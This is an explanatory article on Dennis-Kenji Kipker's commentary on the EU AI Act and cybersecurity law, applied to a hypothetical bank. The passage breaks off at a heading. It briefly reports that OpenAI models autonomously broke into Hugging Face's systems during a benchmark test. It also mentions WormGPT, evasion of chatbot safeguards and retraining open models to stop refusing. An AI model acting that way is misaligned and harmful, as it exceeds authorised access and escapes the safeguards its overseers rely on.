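# Dennis-Kenji Kipker on the EU AI Act and cybersecurity law

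## Kipker's career, his handbook and the laws he writes about

Dennis-Kenji Kipker is a German legal scholar who specialises in IT security law, the rules that require companies and public bodies to protect their computer systems. He is honorary professor at Hochschule Bremen, a university of applied sciences, and scientific director of the cyberintelligence.institute in Frankfurt. He also edits *Cybersecurity*, a legal handbook of more than 1,100 pages published by C.H. Beck.

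In recent years he has commented as a security lawyer on the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. In *Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker explains why European AI regulation falls short*, an interview with The Paypers after a December 2024 conference, he described the Act as the latest extension of a nearly ten-year European tradition of cybersecurity regulation. His career spans almost all of that period.

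### From surveillance law to security law

Kipker earned his law diploma (2011) and doctorate (2015) at the University of Bremen, according to the Riga Graduate School of Law, where he is a visiting professor. His first subject was the limits of state power over data. His list of publications, *Verzeichnis der Veröffentlichungen* (Kipker, 2022), includes a dissertation on modern surveillance technology, published as a book in 2016, and articles on police body cameras and on the spyware that German investigators plant on suspects' devices. In 2015 he and two former data protection commissioners, Alexander Dix and Peter Schaar, attacked a bill to bring back data retention, the duty of telecoms companies to store their customers' connection records. In their title, they called the bill a rushed shot at the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

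Germany passed its first IT Security Act the same year, and his output shifted. He joined VeSiKi, a project that accompanied federally funded research on the IT security of critical infrastructure, and wrote a working paper on the new Act for it. From then on he published short notes on German and European drafts soon after they appeared, including the regulation that defines critical infrastructure, the German law implementing the first EU directive on network security, and the EU Cybersecurity Act. Some of this work was critical, but the title of a 2016 comparison of the first EU directive with German law describes Germany as well prepared for the new European rules.

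He followed foreign law just as closely. He commented on China's draft cybersecurity law in 2015 and the finished law in 2017, then on Russian and Indian rules in 2018 and Japanese and Israeli ones in 2019. Few German lawyers have written about both the details of the federal rules on critical infrastructure and the Chinese law that German exporters have to obey, which is a large part of why parliamentary committees and journalists turn to him. He supplied a 32-page written statement, *Cybersicherheit* (2023), for the Bundestag digital committee's January 2023 hearing on responsibilities for cybersecurity.

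Kipker was research managing director of the Institute for Information, Health and Medical Law at the University of Bremen. He coordinated a North German research school for information security there. During the pandemic, he spoke for the university's Cybersecurity Navigator, an online guide that helps companies find the security and data protection rules for their sector.

Kipker became an honorary professor on 1 October 2021. The University of Bremen's *Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker new Honorary Professor at the HSB* gives the title in full, but several later profiles shorten it to "professor". In Germany an honorary professor normally teaches alongside a main job elsewhere and does not hold a salaried chair. Kipker teaches in the faculty of electrical engineering and informatics, so many of his students are future engineers.

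His profiles differ depending on their dates. The most recent, London Speaker Bureau's *Prof. Dr. DENNIS-KENJI KIPKER*, mentions an award from 2025 and still lists the Bremen honorary professorship. It describes him as founder and scientific director of the cyberintelligence.institute. Other profiles translate "scientific director" as "research director". diruj's *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker* shows that the institute is a limited company (GmbH) and not part of a university. The Riga post covers European and international data protection and IT security law. No public profile gives a start date for the Frankfurt or Riga position.

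### Advisory and business roles

Kipker also works extensively outside the university, and some of this work is commercial. The title page of the 2023 handbook lists him as legal advisor to the VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies. The law firm reuschlaw's *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker* links that role to CERT@VDE, the association's security service for makers of industrial equipment. Kipker is "of counsel" at reuschlaw, meaning that he works with the firm without being a partner. The firm says his current projects include strategy consulting that prepares international companies for new EU cybersecurity rules, and work on streamlining three of the laws described below.

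KuppingerCole's 2024 conference profile, *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker*, also lists him on the advisory board of NordVPN, a Lithuanian provider of encrypted internet connections. The Paypers lists him on the board of directors of CERTAVO AG, a strategy consultancy, while the Riga profile, evidently older, lists him as executive director of Certavo GmbH, a compliance firm in Bremen. London Speaker Bureau mentions supervisory positions at firms but names neither company, so it is uncertain whether he still holds the NordVPN and CERTAVO AG posts.

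Kipker has been appointed to an expert group on cybersecurity in space at the BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. In 2024 he joined the digital advisory board of gematik, the company that runs the shared data network of the German health system. According to Hochschule Bremen, the board assesses gematik's development plans and makes recommendations. The university calls it the highest body in Germany with a say in the digitalisation of the health insurers, though the tasks it lists are advisory. The board's members include representatives of the BSI and the federal data protection commissioner, as well as patients, researchers and ethicists. Kipker said on his appointment that without cybersecurity and data protection, users will not trust digital services and digitalisation will not last.

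He also writes columns for the broadcaster ZDF, *Tagesspiegel*, *Focus online* and *WirtschaftsWoche*, among others. Much of what he has said about AI appeared in interviews and articles for general or business readers, which are a different kind of text from his handbook.

### The handbook

C.H. Beck published the 597-page first edition on 22 April 2020. On the bookseller Schweitzer's *Cybersecurity* page, the publisher describes it as the first single volume to cover all of cybersecurity law together with the matching technical requirements, and as a first reference for companies. To serve that purpose, Kipker's *Cybersecurity* (2020) opens with the structure of the field and then gives a long chapter to encryption, networks and types of attack before it reaches liability, employment law or critical infrastructure. This order is meant to ensure that lawyers understand what a digital signature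 does, for example, before they advise on one.

The second edition, Kipker's *Cybersecurity* (2023), is nearly twice as long as the first and has 49 contributors besides Kipker, up from 19. Its new chapters deal with constitutional law, technical standards and certification, the public authorities, health and social care, and practical scenarios such as a company's first hours after an attack. A rewritten chapter on critical infrastructure covers Germany's second IT Security Act. The international part now has reports on the EU and seven countries, including the United States and South Korea.

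Kipker's foreword, signed in December 2022, explains why the field had grown. The pandemic moved work, schooling and crime online, and attackers hit both large corporations and town halls. Russia's war on Ukraine brought state hackers and activists into the same conflict. He also discusses digital sovereignty, the ability to run one's technology without depending on foreign suppliers or foreign law. He later wrote an article on that theme, about a German move away from Microsoft, in CyberSecurityQuarterly's *Ausgabe 3* (2025). His broadest claim in the foreword is that distrust of foreign states and private actors increasingly drives cybersecurity legislation.

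AI is absent from the foreword, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. The book itself treats the subject in two places. The first is a section of about five pages in the technical chapter, which had no such section in 2020. It explains basic terms and then three uses of machine learning in defence:

- spotting unusual behaviour in a network
- sorting the alarms in a SIEM, a system that collects and compares security logs from across an organisation
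- searching a program's source code for flaws without running the program

The handbook then has about a page on how attackers can target machine-learning systems. The second discussion of AI, on pages 892 to 901, is in a chapter that also deals with blockchain and "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically. This discussion covers the definition of AI, how existing law applies to it, technical standards, new kinds of attack on AI systems and the use of AI for defence. About two pages are on the EU's "legislative initiative" on AI, the bill that became the AI Act.

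The two AI sections together fill roughly 15 pages, less than one and a half per cent of the book. That was reasonable at the time, because the EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024 and a practitioner's handbook has to concentrate on law that binds its readers. But the handbook therefore cannot show what Kipker thinks of the finished Act. He also may not have written the AI sections. German legal handbooks credit each chapter to its own author, and the citation form printed at the front of this one credits the constitutional chapter to Jost-Benjamin Schrooten. The table of contents does not name an author for either AI section. Kipker is certainly responsible for the foreword and the plan of the book, which treat AI as one more technology that can be attacked or used for defence.

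A third edition follows the same plan. Schweitzer lists its chapters, including new ones on insurance and on the IT security of digital products and services, but gives no publication date. AI is still covered in the same chapter as blockchain and smart contracts, which is now headed disruptive technologies and also covers quantum computing.

Kipker is also editor-in-chief of the *International Cybersecurity Law Review*, which Springer has published since 2020. He co-edited a handbook on data protection in the social security system with Friederike Voskamp in 2021. A commentary on Bremen's data protection and freedom of information acts followed in 2022, and in 2023 he co-edited a commentary on information security law with Philipp Reusch and Steve Ritter.

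### The laws

Five terms recur in almost everything Kipker has said since 2023: the AI Act, three other EU laws, and the BSI.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans some practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. It allows high-risk systems only under strict duties. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring or in judging a person's creditworthiness, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a machine. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, document the system, control the quality of the training data and make human oversight possible. A lower tier requires disclosure, so that a chatbot's users, for example, can know they are talking to a machine. Most other systems face few obligations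 under the Act. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power most chatbots, have separate rules, which are stricter for the most capable models.

Kipker describes the Act as an extension of cybersecurity law, but that fits only part of it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks, including attempts to corrupt their training data, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect them against theft and intrusion. The rest of the Act is closer to product safety law and the protection of fundamental rights. For example, a hiring system that was fully secure against hackers would still break the law if its provider had ignored bias in the data.

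NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, obliges many medium and large organisations, in sectors from energy and hospitals to food production, to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. A first warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Each organisation largely chooses its own measures but must fit them to its risks. Its managers are responsible for approving and supervising these measures.

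The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to products. Anyone who sells hardware or software with a digital connection in the EU must design it securely and supply security updates during a support period. Manufacturers must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. If a product contains high-risk AI and satisfies the CRA's security requirements, it generally counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

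The directive on critical entities, (EU) 2022/2557, covers physical threats such as sabotage, terrorism and floods. Member states must identify the operators that essential services depend on, and those operators must assess their risks and prepare for disruption. Germany implements the directive through the KRITIS umbrella act, which the Bundestag passed in January 2026.

| Law | Main dates |
|---|---|
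| AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024; bans apply from 2 February 2025, duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 |
| NIS2 | Deadline for national laws 17 October 2024; German law in force since 6 December 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | In force since 10 December 2024; reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Directive on critical entities | Deadline for national laws 17 October 2024; deadline for identifying critical entities 17 July 2026 |

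The table omits the AI Act's high-risk duties because their dates have moved. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Older guides to the Act and Kipker's statements from before the change are based on the earlier dates.

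In Germany, the BSI, which is subordinate to the interior ministry, does much of the practical work. It began by protecting the federal government's networks, and it still sets minimum standards for federal authorities and helps them after attacks. It also warns the public about insecure products and awards a voluntary security label. Under the German NIS2 law it supervises about 29,500 organisations; previously it dealt with about 4,500.

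## Why Kipker says the AI Act will not stop cybercrime

Kipker's main argument about the AI Act is that criminals will ignore it, so companies have to protect themselves. He made this argument on 3 December 2024 in a twenty-minute keynote at cyberevolution, a security conference in Frankfurt. In the announcement, KuppingerCole's *Why the EU AI Act will not Protect us from Cybercrime* (2024), the organisers said he would explain why prevention with up-to-date technology matters more than abstract regulation.

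### The promises made for the Act

The keynote grew out of an article Kipker wrote for the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* in early 2024, shortly after EU negotiators had agreed on the Act. On stage he summarized the article's theme in English as why European AI regulation is not enough. He repeated its claim that expecting the Act to become an international export was naive. (KuppingerCole's automatic transcript has "expert", almost certainly a mishearing.) He also repeated that industry itself must decide how and with whom it enters strategic partnerships, and added that legal rules alone cannot produce much innovation.

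Kipker was answering Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner. In December 2023 Breton had called the agreement historic and described the Act as a launch pad for European start-ups and researchers in the global AI race. Kipker told his audience to be suspicious when politicians make such promises. German industry was also unimpressed. Börsen-Zeitung's *History repeats itself with Europes AI Act* cites Iris Plöger of the industry association BDI, who feared the Act would hurt the competitiveness of companies that make or use AI. Kipker worried instead that it would achieve too little.

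Breton's promises, as Kipker quoted them, were about clear rules and innovation, not crime. Kipker himself added that the Act was also meant to protect the economy, the state and citizens against illegal uses of AI. Laura Jugel expressed a similar expectation in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a 2025 presentation for the European Commission's AI Office. She listed adaptive malware and automated phishing among the threats from advanced models and presented the Act as the EU's response.

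### Old technologies with good and bad uses

Kipker then contrasted the hopes for AI with its use in crime. He quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Elon Musk on what generative AI would do for humanity, and reviewed news reports from October 2023 to February 2024. According to the last of these, state hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used ChatGPT accounts, some of which OpenAI shut down. He concluded that even inexperienced people could now write phishing emails or deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. They could also attack from many systems at once, leaving a company's staff almost no chance of spotting every attack in time.

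He thought this was true of other technologies too. Cryptocurrencies let people send money across borders without a bank, but they also help criminals launder money and collect ransoms. Encryption protects confidential messages, including messages about crimes. People can use a 3D printer to make useful products or weapons. He thought the best example was the internet, which let companies switch to home working overnight during the pandemic but also spreads hate speech and illegal content. He said the AI Act was no more a historic agreement than any other technology law.

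The comparison is fair, but it supports regulation more than Kipker acknowledged. Money launderers do not obey financial law either, so EU rules require cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. These rules have not ended money laundering, but they let the authorities act through the exchanges, which can lose their licences if they do not comply.

### Administrative law and WormGPT

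Kipker's legal argument was that the Act is administrative law. He listed its contents as bans, high-risk systems, transparency, duties for providers, support for innovation, governance, market monitoring, codes of conduct and penalties. He said such rules will not stop cybercrime because criminals do not care about EU risk categories or even outright bans.

He classified the Act correctly. It rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and Jugel calls it product safety legislation. A separate 2013 directive (2013/40/EU) requires member states to criminalize attacks on information systems. But Kipker's spoken summary left out the chapter that matters most for his argument, the one on general-purpose AI models.

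Kipker's main example was WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that lacks the safeguards of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. He expected such tools to make experienced criminals more efficient and to let beginners attempt crimes they had lacked the skill to commit. He also said that users can evade the safeguards of ordinary chatbots, and that neither the companies nor the law can deal with all of these risks adequately. His conclusion was more modest than the title of his talk. He said that regulation may reduce risks but does not eliminate them, and that AI regulation is still necessary.

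Kipker also discussed how AI tools can aid defence by detecting unusual patterns in network traffic and automatically isolating a compromised system, which shortens the response to an attack. He described transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one kind of attack to defend against similar ones.

He ended with four theses:

1. Whether AI's benefits outweigh its dangers is a purely hypothetical question, because the answer depends on one's perspective. The dangers are considerable either way.
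2. Neither lawmakers nor authorities can reliably protect organisations from AI-based threats. Every company has to act for itself, and that can mean fighting AI with AI.
3. States can do little to regulate or punish attacks that cross borders. Prevention inside companies, through security management systems, is therefore more promising than punishment afterwards.
4. AI is ultimately just another attack vector, a route by which attackers get into a system. Companies must counter it, like every other, with state-of-the-art technical and organisational measures.

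Kipker prefers prevention, but that does not mean he wants less law. The NIS2 directive legally requires such prevention from many companies. The conference announcement linked his keynote to NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, although he named neither on stage. In March 2025 he told the magazine Compliance (2025) that NIS2 could help decisively to reduce weaknesses in digital supply chains if companies implemented it properly, though he found its list of measures more or less arbitrary.

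Criminals ignore NIS2 as well, but the directive protects people by binding the potential victims of an attack. A law that criminals ignore can therefore still protect people if it binds others who can make an attack harder.

### What the Act asks of model providers

The AI Act does bind the companies that provide the models. A criminal who writes phishing emails with a commercial chatbot depends on a company that can refuse the request, notice a pattern of misuse or close the account. OpenAI closed the accounts of the state hackers in Kipker's own example.

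The Act's duties for these companies come in tiers that depend on computing power, as Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024) explains. The strictest tier is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and the Commission can designate other models too. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

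- evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack

The article does not mention criminals who misuse a model. The Act's preamble makes the connection by listing offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives the details. Providers sign the code voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that decline to sign, as Meta did that July, must show compliance another way.

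"Cyber offence" is one of four risks that every signatory with a model in the strictest tier has to examine. The code defines it as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding vulnerabilities automatically or by lowering the skill an attacker needs. The company has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that limit and send the AI Office a report, normally before release. Its safeguards have to withstand attempts to get around them, and may include filtering the training data, monitoring requests and answers, training the model to refuse, or limiting early access to vetted users. If the model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has to send a first report within two days of learning of it.

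These duties address the danger that Kipker described in Frankfurt, that AI equips beginners to carry out professional attacks. The code did not exist when he spoke, but Article 55 was already in the published law. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see the EU's approach to these models as a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance. They also raise questions about whether the EU can enforce this approach.

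The duties leave large gaps. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, but an anonymous seller of criminal software will not file reports with the AI Office. Downloadable weights are a bigger problem. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The Act relaxes some duties for open models, but Article 55 still requires providers of those with systemic risk to assess the danger before release. After release, providers cannot monitor how people use the model or take it back, and a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Article 55 usually does not apply to smaller models.

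SlashNext, the security firm that described WormGPT in July 2023, reported that the tool ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. GPT-J is far too small for the Act's strictest tier, so no duty in Article 55 would have prevented WormGPT. In 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks found that one newer tool sold under the same name used Grok, a model from xAI, and another used Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. xAI can close the account behind the first tool, but Mistral cannot withdraw a model that somebody runs on their own computers. The Act can therefore limit criminal use of the strongest models only as long as companies keep those models on their own servers.

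### Enforcement and influence abroad

Even for those models, the Act's effect depends heavily on enforcement. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In a 2025 interview with Pandagle, *Are Employees Thinking Before Sending Sensitive Company Data to LLMs?*, Kipker said of cybersecurity law that the EU's rules are largely uniform but that member states enforce them with varying intensity, and that smaller countries in particular have less capacity. This criticism applies to only part of the AI Act, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. A small member state's lack of staff therefore matters less for the models that criminals are most likely to misuse.

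National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Even Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities, according to the Science Media Center. Its implementing law came into force on 29 July 2026 and gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

By then the EU had also postponed many of the duties the regulator was supposed to enforce. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the Council approved the delay for high-risk systems on 29 June 2026, while the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 remained. Kipker's keynote and the interviews from 2024 and 2025 predate these decisions, so they cannot include his opinion of them. The delay changes little in his argument about cybercrime, because it did not cover Article 55.

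The delay matters more for his claim that other countries would not adopt the Act, because it is harder to persuade governments to copy rules that the EU itself has postponed. Csernatoni (2025) had already warned in *The EU’s AI Power Play* that the EU's turn towards deregulation could damage its credibility in setting international norms.

Kipker sounded more positive about the Act's global role when he spoke to The Paypers at the Frankfurt conference. He called it the first regulation to take a holistic approach to AI safety and security, and agreed that it was part of a geopolitical strategy to stay ahead of other regions. In the keynote, he had presented the holistic approach as one of Breton's promises and dismissed the Act as "some kind of theoretical administrative thing".

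The two accounts are consistent in substance. The EU can pursue a strategy of leadership even if other countries don't follow, and Kipker told The Paypers that very few were likely to adopt such comprehensive rules, given the American move towards deregulation. This is a politer version of the argument in *Handelsblatt*. A law can also cover companies' use of AI broadly and still do little about criminals. But the accounts differ greatly in emphasis, and anyone who knows only one will misjudge him.

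He also said that many countries were watching to see whether the EU would succeed. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes two expectations of the Act. One is the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become the global standard. The other is "experimentalist" governance, in which the Act is one approach among several and countries respond to each other's rules in a more cooperative and open-ended way. Kipker's remark is closer to the experimentalist view, but he does see something like a Brussels effect in cybersecurity law. He told Pandagle that countries around the world were adapting their laws to European ones, partly to ease exports of digital products to the EU.

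### AI as just another attack vector

In his fourth thesis, Kipker claims that AI-based attacks are not fundamentally different from other attacks and that state-of-the-art security measures are the right answer to them. This was sensible advice in 2024 for an audience that had heard a great deal of hype, but the models of 2026 are a harder test of it.

Some observers now think that ordinary defences have lost much of their value. In Tiekstra's *A digital game of cat and mouse* (2026), Aline Klingenberg of the University of Groningen says of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds large numbers of software flaws, that it is like a physical world in which "you can no longer lock anything". At a May 2026 press briefing, German researchers were more cautious and stressed that finding a vulnerability is different from exploiting it (Science Media Center, *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?*,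 2026).

AI models are getting better at both, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*. Researchers at one of the society's institutes helped develop ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems find and exploit vulnerabilities.

The measures Kipker recommended are still useful despite this progress. Spotting unusual traffic and isolating affected systems can limit an attack, whether a person or a model found the way in.

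The supply of skilled attackers is a bigger problem for Kipker's thesis. Expert attackers used to be scarce, and many companies were safe partly because they were not worth an expert's time. That protection weakens as models learn to do the expert's work, if criminals can get a capable model without its safeguards. Whether they can depends largely on the company that runs the model. As models become stronger, the duties in Article 55 therefore matter more, and it becomes less convincing to leave protection mainly to the companies under attack.

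In July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test with ExploitGym, according to the Max Planck Society. No criminal was involved, whereas the idea of AI as an attack vector assumes that a human attacker uses it. Kipker had argued that the AI Act cannot stop people who ignore the law, but the Act binds OpenAI.

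## Kipker's advice to companies that use AI, applied to a bank

In his keynote, Kipker told companies to protect themselves against AI-based attacks. In two English-language interviews he also advised them on their own use of AI. He told The Paypers, which reports on the payments industry, that banks and other financial institutions should:

- adopt an AI policy before they deploy AI
- keep sensitive information out of chatbots and double-check the results
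- leave the final decision in critical cases to a person
- train their own models on their own high-quality data
- respect the purpose for which they collected customers' data

An invented example helps to test this advice against the law. A German bank buys credit-scoring software, which estimates how likely loan applicants are to repay, and installs it on its own servers. The bank also lets its staff use a general-purpose chatbot.

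Besides the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, two other EU laws matter here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, requires financial companies to manage their IT risks, test their systems and agree security terms with IT suppliers. For banks, DORA largely replaces NIS2.

| Law | Credit-scoring software | Staff chatbot |
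|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Vendor: risk management, documentation, data quality, security. Bank: trained overseers, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, notice to applicants | Few duties, as long as staff do not use it for a high-risk purpose |
| GDPR | Bank: a legal basis for using applicants' data, limits on automated decisions | Bank: a legal basis for any personal data that staff enter, a contract with the provider |
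| DORA | Bank: IT risk management, testing, supplier contracts | The same |
| CRA | Vendor: secure design, updates, reports of exploited vulnerabilities | Provider: the same, if the chatbot comes as an app or other software product |

The GDPR and DORA already apply in full to the bank, while the AI Act's duties for credit scoring and the CRA's main duties start in December 2027.

### An AI policy for the chatbot

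Kipker said fewer than half of German institutions had an AI policy, citing statistics he did not identify. Without a policy, he argued, a company cannot control where its data goes or how others reuse it. In May 2025 he told Pandagle that he had often seen employees enter business secrets into language models, unaware that another user might later receive them in an answer. He also thought people trusted the models' answers too much. He therefore said companies should train their staff and enforce clear guidelines.

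German data protection authorities had raised the same problem earlier. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information warned in the *Checklist for the use of LLM-based chatbots* (2023) that many companies share the same cloud-based model and that providers use what people type for further training. The conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) then focused on chatbots in its guidance for companies and public bodies, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024).

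Kipker's warning fits free accounts best. Providers of business versions commonly promise not to train on customers' inputs, so a bank can remove much of this risk by buying one and telling staff to use nothing else. The bank still passes data to an outside company, so it needs a data processing contract under the GDPR and usually a supplier contract that satisfies DORA.

No EU law requires a document called an "AI policy", but the bank would struggle to comply without one. DORA requires written rules on IT security. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, although in November 2025 the Commission proposed softening that duty.

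The bank's policy also has to specify what employees may use the chatbot for. Suppose a loan officer pastes an applicant's bank statements into it and asks whether the person is creditworthy. The officer has disclosed confidential data and may have used it unlawfully. Kipker's advice about confidential data covers only part of this problem. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If the bank tolerated this practice, it could have the same responsibility for the chatbot as if it had built a credit-scoring system itself.

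### Which banking systems are high-risk

Kipker told The Paypers that financial institutions often work with high-risk AI, particularly in customer data analysis, fraud detection and algorithmic trading. This does not match the Act. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. Algorithmic trading is not on the list, although EU securities law requires firms to control it. Customer data analysis is too broad to classify. It is high-risk if the bank uses it to judge whether someone should get a loan, but usually not if the bank uses it to decide who receives an advertisement for a savings account.

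The question was about the AI Act, and a compliance officer who followed his answer would spend money on the wrong systems. His example of approving a credit line fits Annex III much better than the three areas he named. He may have meant "high-risk" in the everyday sense, since a faulty trading algorithm can lose a bank a lot of money.

### When a person has to decide

According to Kipker, a natural person must always make the final decision in critical cases, such as closing a bank account or approving a credit line. The AI Act does not go that far, as neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a person to decide every loan application. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its result and stop it. Article 26 requires the bank to assign this oversight to people with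 the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to what Kipker described. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, applicants can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. The law therefore permits some fully automated lending decisions, which Kipker's "always" rules out.

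A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that the automated calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score when deciding whether to grant a contract. By the same reasoning, having loan officers approve whatever the software recommends does little to take the bank's decisions outside Article 22. The officers need the time and information to disagree with the software, and their managers should check how often they do.

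Kipker's other example, closing an account, shows why a bank needs to check the two laws separately. If the bank's fraud detection system flags a customer and automatically closes the account, Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply, because the system is not on the Act's high-risk list. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply, because losing an account seriously affects the customer. Kipker misclassified fraud detection under the AI Act, but he was right to want a person involved.

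### Training on the bank's own data

Kipker's most demanding advice was that financial institutions must create and train their own models. He expected this to give them more control and help them avoid the "black box" problem, in which nobody can explain how a model reached its result. He also warned that large language models learn partly from low-quality web data, which can introduce bias. Banks hold large amounts of good data and should use it.

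That is a fair reason not to let a chatbot judge loan applications, but a weaker objection to specialised credit-scoring software. Such software need not contain a language model, and a vendor may have repayment records from many lenders, whereas a small bank has only its own. Training a model in-house also does not make it explainable. A simple statistical model is easier to explain than a neural network, whoever built it.

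The bank's own data can be biased too. The bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If it wrongly turned down people from one district for years, its records contain few examples that could correct the mistake. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) discuss this kind of selection bias as part of a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs influence the data it later learns from. The Act requires providers to deal with such loops in systems that continue to learn during use. Nolte and colleagues add that loops can make even a model with fixed training data less accurate over time.

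Following Kipker's advice would also change the bank's legal position. As a buyer, the bank is a "deployer" under the AI Act and the vendor is the provider. If the bank builds the system for its own use, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The CRA would generally not apply to software that the bank never supplies to anyone else. Kipker did not discuss these consequences in the interview. A large bank may accept the extra work in return for control, but a small one is probably better off with a good vendor contract.

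He pointed out a conflict within his own advice. A bank cannot simply train a model on data it collected to perform a contract. Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to specified purposes, and Article 6 sets out how to judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. The factors include the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the people concerned. Using old repayment records to improve a credit model is easier to justify than using customers' card payment details, which can reveal an illness or trade union membership.

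Kipker said that the AI Act does not directly address data privacy. This is mostly correct, since the Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place. But Article 10 requires the provider's data governance for a high-risk system to cover the original purpose of collecting any personal data in the training set. A bank that ignored Kipker's warning would therefore have trouble complying with both laws.

### What Article 15 requires

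Kipker's advice deals mainly with how a company uses AI. Article 15 of the AI Act covers the system itself, requiring high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle.

Robustness means resilience to errors and unexpected conditions. The credit-scoring software should not produce absurd scores when a field is empty or a recession has changed how people repay. Cybersecurity means resilience to deliberate attacks. The article lists several that are specific to AI, including "data poisoning", in which attackers tamper with the training data, and inputs designed to make the model fail. In other attacks, the attackers try to extract confidential information from the model.

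If 95 of every 100 loan applicants would repay, a model that approves everyone is right 95% of the time but useless to the bank. The Act lets the provider choose how to measure accuracy, and Nolte and colleagues point out that this choice also affects how robust a system appears. Researchers often measure robustness by how far accuracy falls when they disturb the inputs. The accuracy of the model that approves everyone wouldn't fall at all, because its answer never changes.

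Nolte and colleagues found several other difficulties. The Act does not define "lifecycle" or say how much variation still counts as "consistent" performance. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks, which suggests a stricter standard for robustness. They think this could be deliberate, because a provider has more control over its own errors than over attacks by others. The article also requires providers to address "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning research.

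Another problem is that Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most research on robustness covers only models. Besides its model, the bank's system includes a database, a user interface and the program that prepares applicants' data. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider has to assess each component and then combine the results. To separate AI-specific weaknesses from ordinary ones, they suggest imagining that the model is replaced with a program that follows human-written rules. Poisoned training data would then no longer matter, so that weakness is AI-specific, whereas a stolen administrator password would be just as dangerous as before.

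Article 15 of the AI Act mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity, whereas NIS2 and the GDPR also require organisational measures such as training and clear responsibilities. Kipker regards security as a continuing management task, so one would expect him to criticise this omission, but he doesn't mention it in either interview. The gap is small for the bank because DORA requires it to take organisational measures, and Nolte and colleagues note that Article 26 of the AI Act also requires deployers to take them.

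Technical standards should eventually settle many of these questions, because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish by 30 April 2025, but they missed that date. The lack of standards became one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to delay the high-risk duties.

### How the CRA can count for the AI Act

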